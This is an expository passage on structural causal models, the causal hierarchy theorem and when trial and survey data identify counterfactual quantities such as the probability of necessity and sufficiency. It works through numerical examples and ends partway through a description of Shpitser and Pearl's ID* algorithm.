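# When interventional data determine counterfactual quantities in structural causal models

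## Structural causal models and the three kinds of question they answer

A structural causal model is a mathematical description of how the variables in a system produce one another. It has a function for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and unobserved noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. Equations of this kind go back to genetics in the 1920s and econometrics in the 1940s. From the 1990s on, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others built them into a general theory of cause and effect.

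The theory can express questions that no study answers by direct observation. When a patient takes a drug and recovers, we can't observe whether she would have recovered without it, because only one of the two outcomes happens. A quantity is counterfactual if it concerns the same unit under two such conditions. An example is the share of patients who recover with the drug and would not have recovered without it. Courts need such quantities in civil cases. Pearl (2018) points out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that the defendant is the culprit if, more likely than not, the injury would not have occurred but for the defendant's action.

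A randomised experiment measures how often patients recover if everyone gets the drug and how often they recover if nobody does. These two rates differ from the counterfactual quantity, but they sometimes determine it, perhaps with survey data and some assumptions. In other cases, they leave a wide range of values possible. We need a few definitions to distinguish these cases.

### Functions, noise and arrows

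Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model as a set U of noise variables, a set V of observed variables, a set of functions, and a probability distribution P(U). Each observed variable gets its value by an assignment

V_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i),

where pa_i stands for the values of the variable's direct causes (its parents) and u_i for the noise that enters its function. One complete setting u of the noise represents one unit, say a patient together with everything about her that the model leaves unobserved. Given u, nothing random remains, and the functions compute every observed variable in turn.

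Their medical example has three observed variables: hypertension (Z), a drug (X) and survival (Y). A quarter of patients have an unobserved natural resistance to the disease. Among resistant patients, 95% have hypertension, and no other patients do. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and to 10% of the others. A resistant patient always survives with the drug and survives with probability 0.7 without it. A patient without resistance always dies with the drug and survives with probability 0.3 without it. Further noise variables generate these probabilities, so each patient's outcome under each treatment is already determined.

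A model's causal diagram shows which variables enter which functions and omits the rest. It has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and a two-headed arrow between two variables whose functions share noise or whose noise is dependent. Here the arrows run Z → X → Y, and a two-headed arrow joins Z and Y because resistance affects both. A model is Markovian if its noise variables are mutually independent, so that no two observed variables share an unobserved cause. Its diagram then has no two-headed arrows. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note that some authors reserve the name "structural causal model" for models with independent noise. The wider sense, which allows dependent noise, is the useful one for surveys, where people's reasons for choosing a treatment are often related to their outcomes.

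A causal Bayesian network specifies less than a structural causal model. It consists of a causal diagram and the probability of each variable given its parents, without functions or noise variables.

The standard theory assumes that the functions contain no feedback loops, so every setting of the noise yields exactly one value for each variable, before and after any intervention. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) gives a model with a loop whose equations have a solution before an intervention fixes one of the variables, but none afterwards.

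An intervention do(x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and the noise distribution unchanged. Y_x(u) is the outcome unit u would have under this intervention, and its distribution over all units is the interventional distribution, written P(Y | do(x)) or P(Y_x). In the medical example, 74% of the patients who got the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But only 25% would survive if doctors gave the drug to everyone, and 40% would survive if they gave it to no one. The drug looks good in the records because doctors give it mostly to resistant patients.

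This account of interventions assumes that forcing one variable does not change the mechanisms of the others, an assumption usually called autonomy or modularity. Wang and colleagues mention cases where it fails because giving a treatment changes the patient's behaviour or how the outcome is measured, so that the function for Y differs depending on whether the patient chose the treatment or someone imposed it.

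### Three kinds of quantity

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he labels seeing, doing and imagining. In a structural causal model all three come from the same operation, which is to add up the probabilities of the noise settings that satisfy a condition. The conditions differ:

- observational: P(Y = y) adds up P(u) over every u with Y(u) = y;
- interventional: P(Y_x = y) adds up P(u) over every u with Y_x(u) = y;
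- counterfactual: P(Y_x = y, Y_x' = y') adds up P(u) over every u with both Y_x(u) = y and Y_x'(u) = y'.

In the counterfactual sum, the same u must satisfy both conditions. Because the two hypothetical worlds share their noise, the result describes one patient rather than two groups of patients. Restricting the joint distribution to a single intervention gives the ordinary experimental distribution, as Ibeling and Icard (2021) note in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. Recovering the joint distribution from the experimental distributions is harder because many joint distributions, called couplings, have the same two experimental distributions as their margins.

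A quantity is counterfactual if a single probability term in it refers to the same unit under conflicting settings. For a treatment X and an outcome Y, both coded 0 or 1, Y_1 and Y_0 denote the outcome with and without treatment.

- P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1), the average effect, is interventional. Both settings occur, but in separate terms, and an experimenter can estimate each term from a different group of people.
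- P(Y_1 = 1, Y_0 = 0) is counterfactual. It is the probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS: the share of units with the outcome if treated and without it if untreated.
- P(Y_0 = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1) is counterfactual too. It is the probability of necessity, or PN: among treated units with the outcome, the share that would not have had it untreated. Only one subscript appears, but the observed X = 1 conflicts with it.
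- P(Y_0 = 1 | X = 1), the recovery rate that people who took the treatment would have had without it, has the same conflict.

A quantity can involve conditioning without being counterfactual. For example, P(Y | do(x), z) concerns people who show Z = z after the intervention, so Y and Z belong to the same world. Some queries nest one counterfactual inside another, such as the outcome under treatment if a side effect had taken the value it would have had without treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues show that these nested counterfactuals reduce to ordinary ones.

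Interventional and counterfactual answers can differ widely, as in an example that Wang and colleagues take from a textbook by Peters and co-authors. Someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, you guess heads, and you lose. Guessing heads has the same expected payoff as guessing tails, so the interventional effect of the guess is zero. But given that you guessed heads and lost, you would have won $10,000 by guessing tails.

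### Updating, intervening, predicting

With a complete model in hand, anyone can compute a counterfactual. The query has the form P(Y_x | e), where e is the evidence about what actually happened. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, read it as the effect of an action in a state of knowledge that already includes e, which gives a calculation in three steps:

1. Update the noise distribution from P(u) to P(u | e).
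2. Intervene, replacing the function for X by the constant x.
3. Predict Y from the altered functions and the updated noise.

In the medical example, patients who did not get the drug and died make up 0.483 of the population. Resistant patients who did not get the drug and died make up 0.0105, so the update lowers the probability of resistance from 0.25 to 0.0105/0.483, or about 0.022. When the drug is then set to "given", a patient survives exactly when she is resistant, so about 2% of these patients would have lived with the drug. For patients who went without the drug and survived, the same steps give about 11%, so the drug would have killed nearly nine in ten of them. The doctors in this example were choosing well, though one could not tell this from either the survival records or a trial's average effect.

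An experiment cannot reproduce step 1, in which the update carries information about particular patients from the actual world into the hypothetical one. As Pearl says, nobody can re-run an experiment on subjects who have had a drug to see how they would have behaved without it. The calculation can perform this step only because it starts from known functions and a known noise distribution, which researchers seldom have.

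### Four response types and a trial

Noise can stand for anything, such as genes, diet, luck or the weather. When the treatment X and the outcome Y are both binary, most of that detail is irrelevant. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, observe that each noise setting makes Y a function of X, and that only four functions map one binary variable to another. They therefore sort all noise settings into four classes. A unit's class is its response type, which specifies the outcome it would have under each value of the treatment.

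| Response type | Outcome without treatment | Outcome with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | recovers | recovers |
| Helped | does not recover | recovers |
| Harmed | recovers | does not recover |
| Never recovers | does not recover | does not recover |

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of helped units. We cannot observe a unit's type because we see only one of its two potential outcomes.

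Suppose a randomised trial finds recovery probabilities of 0.6 with treatment and 0.3 without. The people who recover with treatment are those who always recover and those whom it helps. The people who recover without it are those who always recover and those whom it would harm. In terms of shares of the population:

always + helped = 0.6

always + harmed = 0.3

The four shares also add up to 1, which gives three equations for four unknowns. Subtracting one line from the other gives helped − harmed = 0.3, the average effect. The trial measures this effect exactly but does not determine the share helped. An effect of 0.3 could mean that treatment helps 30% of people and harms no one, or that it helps 50% and harms 20%.

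Survey data might add information. Imagine two surveys of the population from which the trial drew its subjects, where people choose for themselves whether to take the treatment and half of them take it. In survey A, 90% of takers and 40% of non-takers recover. In survey B, the figures are 80% and 20%. Neither survey matches the trial's 0.6 and 0.3, because takers and non-takers differ in ways that affect recovery. The diagram for a survey therefore has a two-headed arrow between treatment and outcome as well as the ordinary one. Random assignment removes the two-headed arrow. Both surveys are consistent with the trial, provided the treatment works the same way whether people choose it or are assigned it at random.

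### When data determine the answer

Shpitser and Pearl define identification relative to a class of models and a given set of data distributions. A query is identified if it can be computed uniquely from those distributions in every model of the class, so any two models that agree on the distributions must also agree on the query. The definition assumes the distributions are known exactly, so identification does not depend on sample size. A trial with a million patients would estimate the 0.6 and the 0.3 more precisely, but the share of patients helped would still not be identified.

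The definition also means that we can show a query is not identified if we find two models in the class that agree on the data but differ on the query. The trial data are consistent with these two models, among many others.

| Share of population | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | 0.3 | 0 |
| Helped | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Harmed | 0 | 0.3 |
| Never recovers | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each column gives a complete structural causal model once we specify that a fair coin assigns the treatment and a person's type determines the response. In both models, the outcome has probability 0.6 with treatment and 0.3 without it. The PNS is 0.3 in Model 1 and 0.6 in Model 2, so no statistical analysis of the trial alone can identify it.

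Models that agree on every observational and interventional distribution can give opposite answers to a counterfactual question. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two such models, in which half the patients take a treatment and the recovery rate is one half with or without it. In one model the treatment has no effect. In the other, half the patients recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated. For a patient who had the treatment and died, the probability that she would have survived without it is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. Treating the two potential outcomes as independent would give the wrong PNS for both models. Independence implies a PNS of 1/4, but Ibeling and Icard compute 1/2 in the model with opposite responses, and the PNS is 0 in the model where the treatment has no effect.

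Mechanisms also matter in less artificial cases. In an example from Balke and Pearl, Bob goes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and stays away from 90% of those she misses. Tonight both are absent, and the question is how likely Bob would have been to come if Ann had. If illness or work accounts for the parties he misses when she goes, Balke and Pearl put the probability at 90%. If he misses them only when he is angry with her, and when angry he always does the opposite of what she does, the probability is 100%, because their both being absent shows that he is not angry.

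The problem also arises when outcomes are not binary. Bongers and colleagues borrow an example from the statistician Philip Dawid in which the outcomes with and without treatment each follow a standard normal distribution and have correlation ρ. A trial would give the same two distributions whatever the value of ρ. But for an untreated unit with outcome c, the outcome under treatment would have had mean ρc and variance 1 − ρ². If ρ = 1, it would have been exactly c. If ρ = −1, it would have been exactly −c, and if ρ = 0, the observed outcome carries no information about it.

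Some counterfactual quantities can be identified, although for nearly every model even the full set of possible experiments leaves others undetermined. Whether a particular quantity is identified depends on the query, the data and the class of models, and changing any of the three can change the answer.

We first change the query, keeping the trial and survey A, and ask how often the takers would have recovered without treatment, P(Y_0 = 1 | X = 1). This quantity is counterfactual by its formula, but the trial and survey together determine it. The trial's untreated recovery rate of 0.3 is an average over takers and non-takers, each half of the population, and the survey shows that non-takers recover untreated at a rate of 0.4. If q is the takers' untreated recovery rate, then 0.3 = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × q, so q = 0.2. Treatment therefore raised the takers' recovery rate from 0.2 to 0.9. Shpitser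 and Pearl note that this algebra works for any binary treatment, whatever the causal diagram.

Whether a counterfactual quantity is determined depends just as much on the data. The trial alone does not determine q because it does not record who would have chosen the treatment. With survey B in place of survey A, the same algebra gives q = 0.4. The proof about the PNS also fails once survey A is added to the trial. Among takers, 90% recover with treatment and 20% would recover without it. These add up to more than 100%, so at least 10% of takers must recover either way, but Model 2 has nobody of that type. Showing that the trial and survey A together leave the PNS undetermined therefore requires a new pair of models that match both. Such pairs exist because the takers' two recovery rates again give only two equations for the shares of four types.

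The researcher chooses the class of models. It might consist of all models with a given causal diagram, and algorithms exist that decide from the diagram whether experiments identify a query. It might instead exclude certain mechanisms. For example, suppose we use the trial data alone and allow only models in which treatment harms no one. The second equation then gives always = 0.3, the first gives helped = 0.3, and the PNS is identified. This restriction excludes Model 2, which fits the trial data as well as Model 1 does, so the reason for excluding it must come from outside the trial.

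## What a causal Bayesian network and all possible experiments leave open

A causal Bayesian network contains enough to predict the result of every experiment on its variables. In a Markovian model, the probability of a full set of values v is the product of the network's factors P(v_i | pa_i), one for each variable. To work out what happens when someone sets X to x, we delete the factor for X and keep the others:

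P(v | do(x)) = product of P(v_i | pa_i) over all variables except X,

for every v in which X equals x. To set several variables, we delete several factors. When variables share unobserved causes, this formula can give wrong answers. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore define the network for such models as the diagram together with the whole collection of interventional distributions.

Each of these distributions concerns a single setting. The network for our trial has an arrow from treatment to recovery, a probability of 0.5 for treatment, and a two-row table that gives recovery a probability of 0.6 with treatment and 0.3 without. The table doesn't determine whether the people who would recover without treatment would also recover with it. The PNS depends on this information, which is the coupling of Y_1 and Y_0.

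### One table, many mechanisms

The trial gave three equations for the shares of the four response types, so one share is free. If we call the share harmed h, the equations give

always = 0.3 − h, helped = 0.3 + h, harmed = h, never = 0.4 − h.

No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.3, and the PNS can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. Every such h gives a model with exactly the trial's recovery rates. If the two potential outcomes are independent, the PNS is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which corresponds to h = 0.12. The trial gives no more support to independence, a common default assumption, than to any other point in the range.

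Different mechanisms can produce the same trial results but different values of the PNS. Suppose each person has a random number U between 0 and 1, and recovers with treatment if U is below 0.6 and without it if U is below 0.3. Everyone who recovers untreated then also recovers treated, and the PNS is 0.3. If people instead recover without treatment when U is above 0.7, the trial's results stay the same, but nobody recovers under both conditions, and the PNS is 0.6. With a separate random number for each condition, it is 0.42. Anyone who simulates the network on a computer has to choose a scheme of this kind, perhaps without noticing. For the same trial, a program that compares U with the recovery probability gives a PNS of 0.3 if it reuses the same random numbers in both arms and 0.42 if it draws new ones.

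The probability of necessity (PN) is just as uncertain. It is the share of treated patients who recovered but would not have recovered untreated, among all treated patients who recovered. This share is (0.3 + h)/0.6, which ranges from one half to one.

Stuart Armstrong described the same problem in a forum post, *Causal graphs and counterfactuals*. One binary variable, B, equals another, A, with probability 0.75, whatever the value of A. B might copy A three quarters of the time and invert it otherwise. If we then see that A and B are equal, B must have been copying, so it would certainly have changed if A had. Alternatively, B might copy A half the time, be stuck at 0 a quarter of the time and be stuck at 1 the remaining quarter. This gives the same probabilities for B given A, but seeing that A and B are equal now leaves a probability of only 2/3 that B was copying and would have changed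 if A had. Armstrong observed that someone could physically build B either way, or in any way between the two, and that the causal graph does not capture the difference.

A reply to the post confirmed that P(B | A) is insufficient to determine the counterfactual and gave Pearl's remedy, which is to use a structural causal model with all the uncertainty in its noise variables. Armstrong had already been handling uncertainty this way, but without a theoretical justification. Such a model makes the counterfactual well defined but doesn't determine which functions are correct, and the reply added that the distribution of A and B cannot in general distinguish between the possible functions.

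### Models that agree on every experiment

More varied experiments would not settle the value of h. With two variables there are few possible experiments, and Ibeling and Icard give a pair of models that agree on all of them. In both models, nobody takes the treatment unless an experimenter assigns it. The number ε can be anything between 0 and 1/2.

| Share of population | Original model | Altered model |
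|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | 1/2 | 1/2 − ε |
| Helped | 0 | ε |
| Harmed | 0 | ε |
| Never recovers | 1/2 | 1/2 − ε |

If we only observe, everyone goes untreated and half recover in both models. If we treat everyone, those who always recover and those whom treatment helps will recover. They make up 1/2 of the population in the original model and (1/2 − ε) + ε = 1/2 in the altered one. If we forbid treatment, those who always recover and those whom treatment would harm will recover, which is again 1/2 in both models. Setting the outcome has no effect on treatment, because the arrow runs from treatment to outcome, and setting both variables leaves nothing to measure. The models therefore agree on every possible experiment, but the PNS is 0 in the original model and ε in the altered one. Among people who went untreated and did not recover, the share who would have recovered with treatment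 is 0 in the original model and 2ε in the altered one.

To get the altered model from the original, we take a share ε of the people who always recover and an equal share of those who never do, and swap their outcomes under treatment. The second group gains as many treated recoveries as the first loses, so the totals stay fixed. We can produce the one-parameter family for our trial the same way, by starting from the model in which treatment harms no one and varying the size h of the swap.

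Bareinboim and colleagues apply a swap to their medical example, where doctors consider hypertension when deciding whether to give the drug. Some resistant patients survive only if they get it. Among those with hypertension, some have doctors who give the drug only to patients with hypertension, and others have doctors who give it only to patients without. The swap removes 0.5% of the population from each of these two groups and replaces them with 0.5% who get the drug whatever their blood pressure and 0.5% who never get it. The share of patients who get the drug and survive stays the same whether an experimenter induces hypertension, prevents it or leaves it alone. The results of experiments that assign the drug directly also stay the same. But the share who would survive both with hypertension induced and with it prevented rises from 17.5% to 18%.

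*Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with no unobserved common causes, in which the evidence determines the noise exactly. X₁ and X₂ are fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and a noise variable N takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability. When the coins differ, X₃ equals X₂ if N = 0 and X₁ otherwise. When the coins agree, model A sets X₃ = N and model B sets X₃ = 2 − N. Both N and 2 − N are uniform on 0, 1 and 2, so the models have the same observational and interventional distributions.

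Suppose we observe X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0 and X₃ = 0. Because the coins differ and X₃ equals X₂, N must be 0 in both models. If X₁ had been 0, the coins would have agreed, and X₃ would have been 0 in model A but 2 in model B. Knowing the value of N doesn't determine the counterfactual, because we don't know how the noise enters the function.

Peters and colleagues use the example to mark a limit of their own method. They study models in which each variable is a function of its parents plus independent noise, and prove that, under mild conditions, the observational distribution of such a model determines the whole causal diagram. But they add, "We do not claim that we can predict counterfactual statements." Their caution is justified. Suppose data fit Y = f(X) + N perfectly, with N symmetric around zero. The data would fit equally well if the true equation were f(X) + N for negative X and f(X) − N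 for positive X. For a unit with X = −1 whose outcome was 2 above f(−1), the additive equation implies that the outcome under X = 1 would have been 2 above f(1), while the other equation implies 2 below. Experiments can confirm the diagram and the function f, but they cannot determine whether a unit's noise keeps its sign when X changes from negative to positive.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

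Bareinboim and colleagues prove that constructed pairs of models like these are typical. They say that a model's counterfactual distributions collapse to its interventional ones if every model with the same observed variables and the same interventional distributions also has the same counterfactual distributions. We could then learn the answer to any counterfactual question about the model by running enough experiments.

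The causal hierarchy theorem concerns models without feedback loops that have finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values. Two models count as the same point if they agree on every counterfactual distribution, so relabelling the noise does not create a new one. Each point is then a list of K probabilities for some finite K, and the points form a convex subset of [0, 1]^K. The theorem is that the points at which any level of the hierarchy collapses to a lower one have measure zero under Lebesgue measure on this set (the ordinary notion of length, area or volume). This covers both the step from observation to experiment and the step from experiment to counterfactual. In the first step, collapse never happens, because for every model there is another with the same observational distribution and different causal effects.

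Counting dimensions in the smallest case shows why collapse has measure zero. Suppose a binary treatment X precedes a binary outcome Y, recovery. A person either takes the treatment or doesn't when left alone, and has one of four response types, so there are eight kinds of people and seven free probabilities. The observational distribution of X and Y fixes three of these, and the two arms of a trial fix two more. The remaining two describe how the treated and untreated outcomes are coupled, one among takers and one among non-takers. Collapse requires the data to fix both. If both groups exist, this happens only when each has a recovery rate of exactly 0 or 1 in at least one condition, treated or untreated. The distributions that satisfy these equalities form sets of lower dimension, which have no volume, just as a line has no area.

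The general proof uses swaps like those above. It requires only that the variables have some non-trivial probabilistic relationship, so that there is something to swap.

Bareinboim and colleagues also state the theorem in terms of probability. If we draw a model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that it collapses is 0. But real mechanisms need not come from a smooth distribution. The theorem doesn't make it unreasonable to give a 10% probability to the hypothesis that a treatment always works, even though the models that satisfy this hypothesis form a set of measure zero.

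### The topological version and what experiments can verify

Ibeling and Icard prove a companion theorem that does not rely on a choice of measure. Each point in their space is a family of interventional distributions, one for each possible experiment, rather than a model. Two families are close if they assign nearly the same probabilities to experimental results. The space allows infinitely many observed variables, as in a time series with no end.

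Their proof starts from two strict inequalities. For our treatment and recovery, these are

0 < P(Y_1 = 0) − P(X = 1, Y = 0) < P(X = 0),

0 < P(X = 0, Y = 0) < P(X = 0).

The difference in the upper line is the share of the population who are untreated and would not recover if treated. P(X = 0, Y = 0) is the share who are untreated and do not recover. The inequalities therefore require that some but not all untreated people would recover with treatment, and that some but not all of them recover without it.

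The trial and survey A satisfy both conditions, because the difference is 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 and P(X = 0, Y = 0) is 0.3, both strictly between 0 and 0.5. Of the non-takers, 30% would recover with treatment and 40% recover without it.

When these inequalities hold, the untreated group must contain either both people who always recover and people who never do, or both people whom treatment would help and people whom it would harm. If a small share of one type swaps outcomes under treatment with an equal share of the other, the PNS changes but the experimental results do not. This is another proof that the trial and survey A do not identify the PNS.

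With more variables, Ibeling and Icard swap everything that would happen downstream of the treatment, so that the altered and original models also agree on experiments on the other variables. Their construction requires the treatment to come first in the order of the variables, and it changes the probability of sufficiency (the chance that treatment would have produced recovery in someone who went untreated and did not recover). With the roles of treatment and no treatment reversed, it changes the probability of necessity. Knowing the temporal order of the variables does not rule out the altered model, because both models have the same order.

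The inequalities hold in every model if < is replaced by ≤, so one fails only when its two sides are exactly equal. The interventional families that satisfy such an equality form a nowhere dense set, meaning that every region of the space contains a smaller region with no members of the set. A countable union of nowhere dense sets is called meager. Ibeling and Icard proved that the interventional families that determine every counterfactual distribution form a meager set.

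The theorem limits what experiments can establish. Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis experimentally verifiable if there is a sequence of tests, one for each sample size, whose chance of accepting the hypothesis stays below a fixed bound at every sample size when it is false and approaches 1 as the data grow when it is true. They generously assume that the experimenter gets a sample from every conceivable experiment at each step. Building on work by Genin and Kelly, they show that the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets of the space, meaning sets that contain all points sufficiently close to any of their members. A meager set contains no open set except the empty one, so no hypothesis that licenses arbitrary counterfactual inferences from observational and experimental data is experimentally verifiable.

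For example, no number of recoveries can verify the hypothesis that a treatment works for everyone, though a single failure would refute it. A treatment that works 99.99% of the time would produce a thousand recoveries in a thousand patients about nine times in ten. With a larger sample, the same problem arises for rates closer to 100%.

The hypothesis that treatment harms no one is an assumption about mechanisms, and in our family it means that h = 0. Every other value of h gives the same experimental results, so no experiment could favour this hypothesis. Whether researchers should rely on such assumptions is disputed.

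"Generic" thus has two senses in this literature. A property is generic in the measure sense if the exceptions have measure zero, and in the topological sense if they are meager. Neither implies the other, since the real line splits into a set of measure zero and a meager set. The two theorems here have similar conclusions, although they concern different spaces. Both senses differ from the everyday idea that exceptions are rare in practice, and neither gives the size of the gap. In a trial, the range of possible values for the PNS is as wide as the smallest of four numbers, the rates of recovery and non-recovery in the two arms. If 99% recover with treatment and 1% without, the PNS lies between 0.98 and 0.99. The trial does not identify the exact value, but few people would need to know more. Experiments can also verify that a recovery rate exceeds some level below 1, such as 98%, and therefore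 that the range is narrow, even though the corollary rules out certainty about the exact value.

### Exceptions

In some models, experiments settle every counterfactual. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X. Any model with the same experimental results must make Y copy X for every unit, since otherwise Y would sometimes differ from the value we set for X. All units then have the same response type, so there is only one possible coupling. The same holds in any fully deterministic model, because each experiment has only one possible result and there is only one way to combine those results into a joint distribution.

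Trial data determine the PNS without further assumptions whenever one arm has a recovery rate of 0 or 1. For example, if everyone recovers with treatment and 30% recover without it, then 30% would recover either way and the other 70% would recover only with treatment, so the PNS is 0.7.

Ibeling and Icard extend this to infinitely many variables and assume that the model is not fully deterministic. In their example, each variable is certain to be 1 if we set any earlier variable to 1, and follows a fair coin if we set all the earlier ones to 0. Although this model is not deterministic, no coupling remains open, because each variable's result is uncertain under at most one setting of the earlier variables.

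Researchers can also learn mechanisms from other sources and compute counterfactuals from the resulting model. Bareinboim and colleagues mention Newtonian physics and molecular biology as fields where this may be feasible.

### Individual queries and restricted classes

Collapse requires experiments to determine every counterfactual quantity, so a single undetermined quantity prevents it, even if all the others are identified. Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result. They also derive from it the slogan that answering questions at one level requires knowledge from that level or a higher one. The slogan is too strong as a claim about each individual question. For example, the takers' recovery rate without treatment is a counterfactual quantity, but we can calculate it as 0.2 from the trial and survey A.

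Their own closing example makes the same point. Patients choose between a human doctor and an AI system that cannot explain its decisions. Three quarters choose the AI, and 90% of them survive, compared with 80% of those who choose the doctor. A trial then finds that about 89% would survive if everyone had the AI and about 94% if everyone had the doctor. Bareinboim and colleagues use the full model to compute how each group would fare with the treatment it did not choose, and they present the results as knowledge from the counterfactual level. But the survey and the trial already contain the answer. If r is the survival rate that those who chose the doctor would have had with the AI, then

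0.8875 = 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × r,

which gives r = 0.85. The same algebra gives 98% for those who chose the AI, had they seen the doctor. Each group would do better with the treatment it did not choose, and a policy of giving patients that treatment would raise survival to 95%. The data do not determine how many patients would survive with the AI and die with the doctor. That is a PNS, and it depends on the coupling within each group.

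The theorems also do not rule out identifying counterfactual quantities under added assumptions. The definition of collapse counts every model with the same observed variables as a rival. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) describes identification as requiring agreement only among the models that satisfy certain reasonable assumptions. For example, the models in which treatment harms no one have measure zero among all models, so a theorem about almost all models need not hold for them, and within that class the trial still identifies the PNS.

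Some restrictions, such as assuming that there are no unobserved common causes, don't help. Under that assumption, we can find every interventional distribution from the product formula without experiments. But we still can't determine the PNS in our trial, because random assignment has already removed the common causes and every value of h is still possible. Peters and colleagues' models A and B also satisfy the assumption, so it excludes neither. A useful restriction has to exclude at least one model from every pair that gives the same data but different answers to the query.

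A causal diagram sometimes settles the value of a counterfactual quantity. For example, if the diagram has no directed path from treatment to outcome, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) must be 0. For less obvious diagrams, each query needs its own proof, and *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) develops methods for deciding such cases.

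## Checking the query against the causal diagram

We used the trial and survey A together to work out how often takers would have recovered without treatment. To decide whether to extend the treatment to people who now go without it, we also need to know how often they would recover with it. Comparing that rate with their actual recovery rate gives the effect of treatment on the untreated.

Write y_x for the event that Y would equal y if we set X to x, and let x' be the other value of a binary treatment. Everyone chooses either x or x', so

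P(y_x) = P(y_x, x) + P(y_x, x').

People who chose x already live under x, so their outcome under x is the one the survey recorded, and the first term on the right is just P(x, y). This step is called consistency. Rearranging gives

P(y_x | x') = [P(y_x) − P(x, y)] / P(x').

In survey A, non-takers would recover at a rate of (0.6 − 0.45)/0.5 = 0.3 if treated. They recover at a rate of 0.4 without treatment, so treating them would lower their recovery rate by 10 percentage points, even though the trial found an average benefit of 30. In survey B, non-takers would recover at a rate of 0.4 if treated, compared with 0.2 without treatment, so treating them would help.

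The algebra fails with a third treatment value. Suppose people choose between no treatment, a low dose and a high dose, a third of them each. A trial finds that 60% recover on the high dose, and 90% of those who choose it recover. If a and b are the rates at which people who chose no treatment and people who chose the low dose would recover on the high dose, then

0.6 = (0.9 + a + b)/3,

so a + b = 0.9, and a can be anything from 0 to 0.9. Trials of the other doses don't help, because they measure different potential outcomes. The data fix only the average of a and b, 0.45.

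Knowledge of the causal structure can fill the gap. Suppose the drug affects recovery only by raising the level of a hormone, W, and people's reasons for choosing a dose affect W only through the dose. The diagram is X → W → Y, with a two-headed arrow between X and Y. For this diagram Shpitser and Pearl (2009), in *Effects of Treatment on the Treated*, derive

P(y_x | x') = sum over w of P(y | w, x') P(w | x).

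We take the recovery rate at each hormone level among people who chose x' and average these rates, weighting them by how common each level is among people who chose x. The formula works for any number of doses and requires no trial data. In survey A, suppose 90% of takers and 10% of non-takers have a high hormone level, and non-takers recover at a rate of 0.2875 if their level is high and 0.4125 if it is low. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.2875 + 0.1 × 0.4125 = 0.3, the same answer as before.

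### One copy of the diagram for each world

For other queries, Shpitser and Pearl found a general method that takes a causal diagram and the results of all possible experiments, and either returns a formula for the query or reports that none exists. Their main example is a patient who takes two drugs, in doses X and D. The first drug affects a symptom Y through a variable W, and the second affects Y through another symptom, Z. Something unobserved influences both X and Y. The diagram is therefore X → W → Y and D → Z → Y, with a two-headed arrow between X and Y.

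The patient took dose x' of the first drug (X) and dose d of the second (D), and we know that Z takes the value z when D is set to d. The query is the probability that she would have had symptom y if she had taken dose x of the first drug, written P(y_x | x', z_d, d). It involves three worlds: the actual one, one in which someone sets D to d, and one in which someone sets X to x.

We first draw the diagram three times, once for each world. In each copy, we delete the arrows into any variable that an intervention sets in that world. All three copies share their noise variables because they describe the same patient. Balke and Pearl earlier drew such graphs for two worlds and called them twin networks.

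Some of the copies are duplicates. Two copies of a variable have the same function and the same noise, so they must be equal whenever their parents have equal values. We work down from the top of the diagram and merge the copies that pass this test:

- D is the same in the actual world and under do(x), and X is the same in the actual world and under do(d), since neither has an observed parent.
- W is the same in the actual world and under do(d), because its parent X is. W_x stays separate, because its parent has the value x instead of x'.
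- Z is the same in all three worlds. In two of them its parent is the patient's own dose D, which we know was d, and in the third someone sets D to that same value.
- Y is the same in the actual world and under do(d). Y_x stays separate, because it depends on W_x.

Without the merging, we would miss an independence. D_x and Y_x are independent given Z, because Z and Z_x are the same variable. But the unmerged graph still has the path D_x → Z_x → Y_x, and conditioning on Z doesn't appear to block it. Merging can also settle a query immediately, since the query has probability 0 if it assigns two different values to what turns out to be a single variable.

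We then keep only the variables in the query and their causes. This leaves the counterfactual graph x → W_x → Y_x and D → Z → Y_x, with a two-headed arrow between X and Y_x. The patient's actual dose X no longer causes anything in this graph and matters only as evidence about the noise that affects Y_x.

Next, we split the graph into c-components, which are sets of variables linked by two-headed arrows, either directly or through a chain. Values fixed by an intervention belong to no c-component. Here the c-components are {X, Y_x}, {W_x}, {Z} and {D}. Because different c-components have independent noise, the joint probability is a product of one factor per c-component. In each factor, we set all the variables outside the c-component to fixed values.

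The last step is to check each factor for conflicting values of the same variable. If a factor has none, we can combine all its settings into a single intervention, and the factor becomes the result of an experiment that someone could run.

### ID* and IDC*

Shpitser and Pearl turn these steps into two algorithms. The first, ID*, handles a list of events in one or more worlds, without conditioning. In words, it works as follows:

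1. If an event is impossible, such as X = x' in a world where someone set X to x, return 0. Remove events that are certain, such as X = x in that world. If no events remain, return 1.
2. Build the counterfactual graph and rename the merged variables in the query. If one variable now has two values, return 0.
3. If the graph has several c-components, write the probability as a product of one factor for each, summed over the values of any variables that the query does not mention. Apply ID* to each factor.
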